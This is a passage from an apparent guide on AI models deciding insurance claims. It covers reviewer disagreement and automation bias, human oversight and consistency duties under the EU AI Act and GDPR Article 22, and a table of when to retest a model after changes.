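People also disagree about borderline cases. When Peng and colleagues had two groups label the same 2,458 requirements as met or not met, the groups agreed on 90.4%, even though the hired annotators had passed a pilot test and received extra training. Against the final labels, people scored 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding work, while the best models scored 94.7 and 89.4, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The comparison probably favours people, because the final labels came from settling disagreements between the same two groups. So a reviewer is not necessarily more accurate than the model, and two claimants with cases like B could still get different results from different reviewers.

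Reviewers also tend to accept the machine's suggestion, which is called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Radiologists rated scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Claims handlers may behave differently, but an insurer shouldn't assume they are free of this bias.

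In the worked example, suppose reviewers who see the model's decision overturn only half of its errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions. The break-even point then rises from 9% to about 11.5%, because each review is less useful.

An insurer can reduce reviewers' bias toward the model's decisions by having them record their own decision before they see the model's. It can measure the bias by adding old claims with deliberately wrong suggestions to the queue and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch. It can also check how consistent reviewers are by having two people independently review a random sample.

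### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties in *Article 15* now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling ordinary property claims. These duties therefore apply to an employer that screens applicants but may not apply to the insurer in the example.

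Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". It doesn't set a flip rate or a number of runs. Its second paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose.

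Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override a system's output or stop the system, and they should be aware of automation bias. A reviewer who approves every suggestion would provide little effective oversight.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The article may still apply when a person makes the final decision. In the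 *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so operators should check the version in force.

None of these provisions expressly requires an operator to rerun individual decisions or test how they respond to rewording or argument. The consistency requirements in Articles 9 and 15 come closest, but they concern the system as a whole. Repeat tests could help an operator show that its system performs consistently, and the right to contest a decision gives the operator a practical reason to know which decisions are close.

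### When to retest

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | All three kinds of test on a fixed set of saved claims, then the threshold |
| New prompt, form or list of options | Harmless changes, pressure and the threshold |
| Compression or new server software | Repeated runs, especially of close cases |
| New users or a new mix of claims | Error rates and the threshold, on a fresh labelled sample |
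| New arguments among claimants or staff | Pressure, using those arguments |

The threshold appears in most rows because its meaning can change even when accuracy hardly does. The developers of Kev-9B had adjusted its probabilities on questions with few options. When Rafe and Das gave it 150 options, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 37.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 without the adjustment. Small changes to the software around a model can also affect its accuracy. When they removed the label before each option's description, another decision model's accuracy on the assistant requests rose by 6.8 points.

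A change in the questions can have a similar effect. Moon chose an external threshold using one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a required confidence of 75%, the threshold did worse than offering the models "I abstain" as a reply. An insurer that starts selling to a new group of customers should therefore label some of the new customers' claims before relying on its old threshold.

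A provider can also update a model without notice, so an operator should rerun a small fixed set of claims on a schedule. The set should include claims known to be close calls, each run enough times to show whether the model reaches one decision much more often than another.
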